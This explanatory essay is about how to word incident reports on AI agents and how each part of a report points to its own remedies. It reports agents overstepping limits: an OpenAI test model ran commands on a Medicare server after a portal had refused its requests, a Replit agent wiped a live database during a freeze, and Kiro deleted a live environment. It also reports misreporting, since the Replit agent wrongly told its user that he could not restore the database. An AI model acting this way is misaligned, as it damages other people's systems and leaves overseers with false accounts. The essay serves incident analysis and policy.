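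Making the machine sound mindless has a drawback too, because it can protect the people who chose the system even though their decisions haven't changed. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible.

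In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues varied only whether they described the AI behind an artwork as a tool or an agent. Calling it an agent seemed to shift responsibility from the artist who used it towards its developers. That would give the maker of a coding agent a reason to call it a tool, and its customers a reason to call it an agent.

The other experiment concerned a human accident. In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky (2010) asked people about the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. People who read that he "tore" her costume proposed fines 53% higher than people who read that the costume "tore". The wording affected even people who had watched the video.

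None of these experiments used incident reports on language-model agents, and investigators may be less suggestible than volunteers reading short stories. But incident reports also reach journalists, ministers and customers, who often read only the summary.

### Choosing the verb

A log is enough to support a plain verb such as "deleted", as with the account that Opus 4.7 deleted. "Panicked", "ignored" and "refused" also attribute a state of mind or an attitude, "infiltrated" suggests stealth, and "bypassed" implies a barrier. "Accidental" does the opposite, ruling out an intention that nobody has investigated.

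The safest practice is to use a plain active verb for each thing the agent or a person did. Statements about knowledge or motive belong in a separate entry with their evidence. The table shows the three incidents written this way.

| Reading | Poor sentence | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act, Medicare | A rogue agent refused to take no for an answer and infiltrated Medicare. | The agent ran commands on a Medicare statistics server. The prime minister says that the portal had first refused its requests. |
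| Event, Medicare | An accidental access event occurred during an evaluation. | During an OpenAI evaluation, a model ran commands on a government server. OpenAI found this about eight weeks later. |
| Act, Replit | The agent panicked, destroyed the database and lied about it. | The agent wiped the live database during a freeze and wrongly told its user that he couldn't restore it. |
| Event, Replit | Data loss resulted from inadequate separation of environments. | The agent wiped the live database. Replit had not separated it from the development database. |
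| Human error, Kiro | User error caused an outage. | Kiro deleted a live environment, using an engineer's permissions that Amazon says were too broad. |

The corrections are a little longer, mostly because each names more than one party. They also leave out some claims that may be true, such as that the Replit agent lied.

### A model report

The following report uses only public information about the Medicare incident. An investigator at OpenAI could fill in much more.

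- Observed actions: *On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model sent commands through the public interface of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The server ran them without an account or password. The model read internal files and settings and created at least one file. OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of whether it retrieved credentials. OpenAI found no access to individual records.*
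- Norm breached: *Implied limit of a research task: do not run commands on an outsider's server without permission. OpenAI says it did not authorise the actions. It has not published the model's instructions, so it is unclear whether they stated this limit. Using the address that required no login was not in itself a breach.*
- Evidence about knowledge: *The prime minister says the portal repeatedly refused requests before the model found another way in. If so, the model had received some indication that its access was limited. No published reasoning shows how it interpreted the refusals. Not determined.*
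- Rate and exposure: *Unknown. OpenAI has reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs and notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. It has not published the number of runs in which a model had internet access and could not find what it was looking for.*
- Human decisions: *OpenAI ran the model without the usual safeguards of its public models. It had documented the incident by 12 August and notified Services Australia on 10 September. Services Australia ran a portal with an exploitable weakness, did not detect the access, and read the notification a day after it arrived.*
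- Confidence: *High that the model ran commands, because OpenAI admits it and Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability. Moderate that the model saw no individual records, because this rests mostly on OpenAI's review. Low for any statement about what the model knew.*

Writers are most likely to fall into false precision in the rate entry. Dividing 100 organisations by billions of runs would be as misleading as dividing the Claude break-ins by 481 million transcripts. Several runs may also have affected the same organisation, and OpenAI's review is still going on. "Unknown" is more informative than the quotient, because readers can see from it that somebody still has to count the relevant runs.

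For the knowledge entry, the UK AI Security Institute's wording after its own incident is a useful model. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers say they aren't yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. This leaves the question open, except that "when" implies the agent did understand at some point, so "whether, and if so when" would be better.

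The norm entry records a breach, though it may look too lenient, since a person who ran commands on a government server could hardly excuse it by saying that nobody had told them not to. The missing instructions matter because they affect the remedy. If OpenAI had told the model to stay out of non-public systems, the instruction failed and the company needs something stronger. If it hadn't, an obvious first step is to write that instruction.

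### Which remedies follow

Each entry supports its own remedies, and a fix based on the wrong entry may miss the problem.

| Entry | Remedies it supports | For the Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed actions | Repair the damage, close the way in, warn those affected | Fix the interface and replace any credentials that the model could have read |
| Norm breached | State the limit, and enforce it with software where possible | Restrict research agents to published material and block commands to outside servers |
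| Evidence about knowledge | Training against pressing on, or clearer signals about access | Obtain the logs before choosing between them |
| Rate and exposure | Set the level of monitoring, or suspend the agent | Count runs with internet access and a hard question |
| Human decisions | Change permissions, supervision, deadlines or the law | Monitor internal models live and set a deadline for notification |
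| Confidence | Decide what to check next and when to update the report | Have an independent examiner check OpenAI's findings |

Only the knowledge entry requires deciding what the model was aware of, and its remedies differ most depending on the answer. If the model recognises a refusal and carries on, it needs different training, and other users should be told. A model that mistakes a refusal for a technical glitch might behave well if websites returned a clear notice that automated access is not allowed. Until OpenAI or the government releases the logs, it would be sensible to do some of both.

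The Australian government's plans rely mainly on the entry for human decisions. It has accepted 18 recommendations from an unpublished review. One is to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that engages in harmful conduct. As Bot Mutiny quotes it, the offence would apply if a company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The prosecution would have to prove what the model did and what the company failed to do, but apparently not what the model intended. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", which is also about what people knew.

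Such an offence would make the Replit and Kiro reports harder to write, because "developing a model" and "setting its permissions" may be the work of different companies. The company that trained the model could blame the platform, and the platform could blame the customer. An entry that dates each decision and names whoever made it would at least help a court determine whose decisions to examine.

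The confidence entry also lets a company report sooner, because it can describe the observed actions within a day or two and mark the rest as unknown. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the choice is, for now, up to the companies. The Australian review also recommended exploring protections for developers who report incidents promptly. Those protections would need to cover honest mistakes in a first report, such as wrongly stating that nobody's credentials were affected, or companies will have a reason to wait until they are certain.
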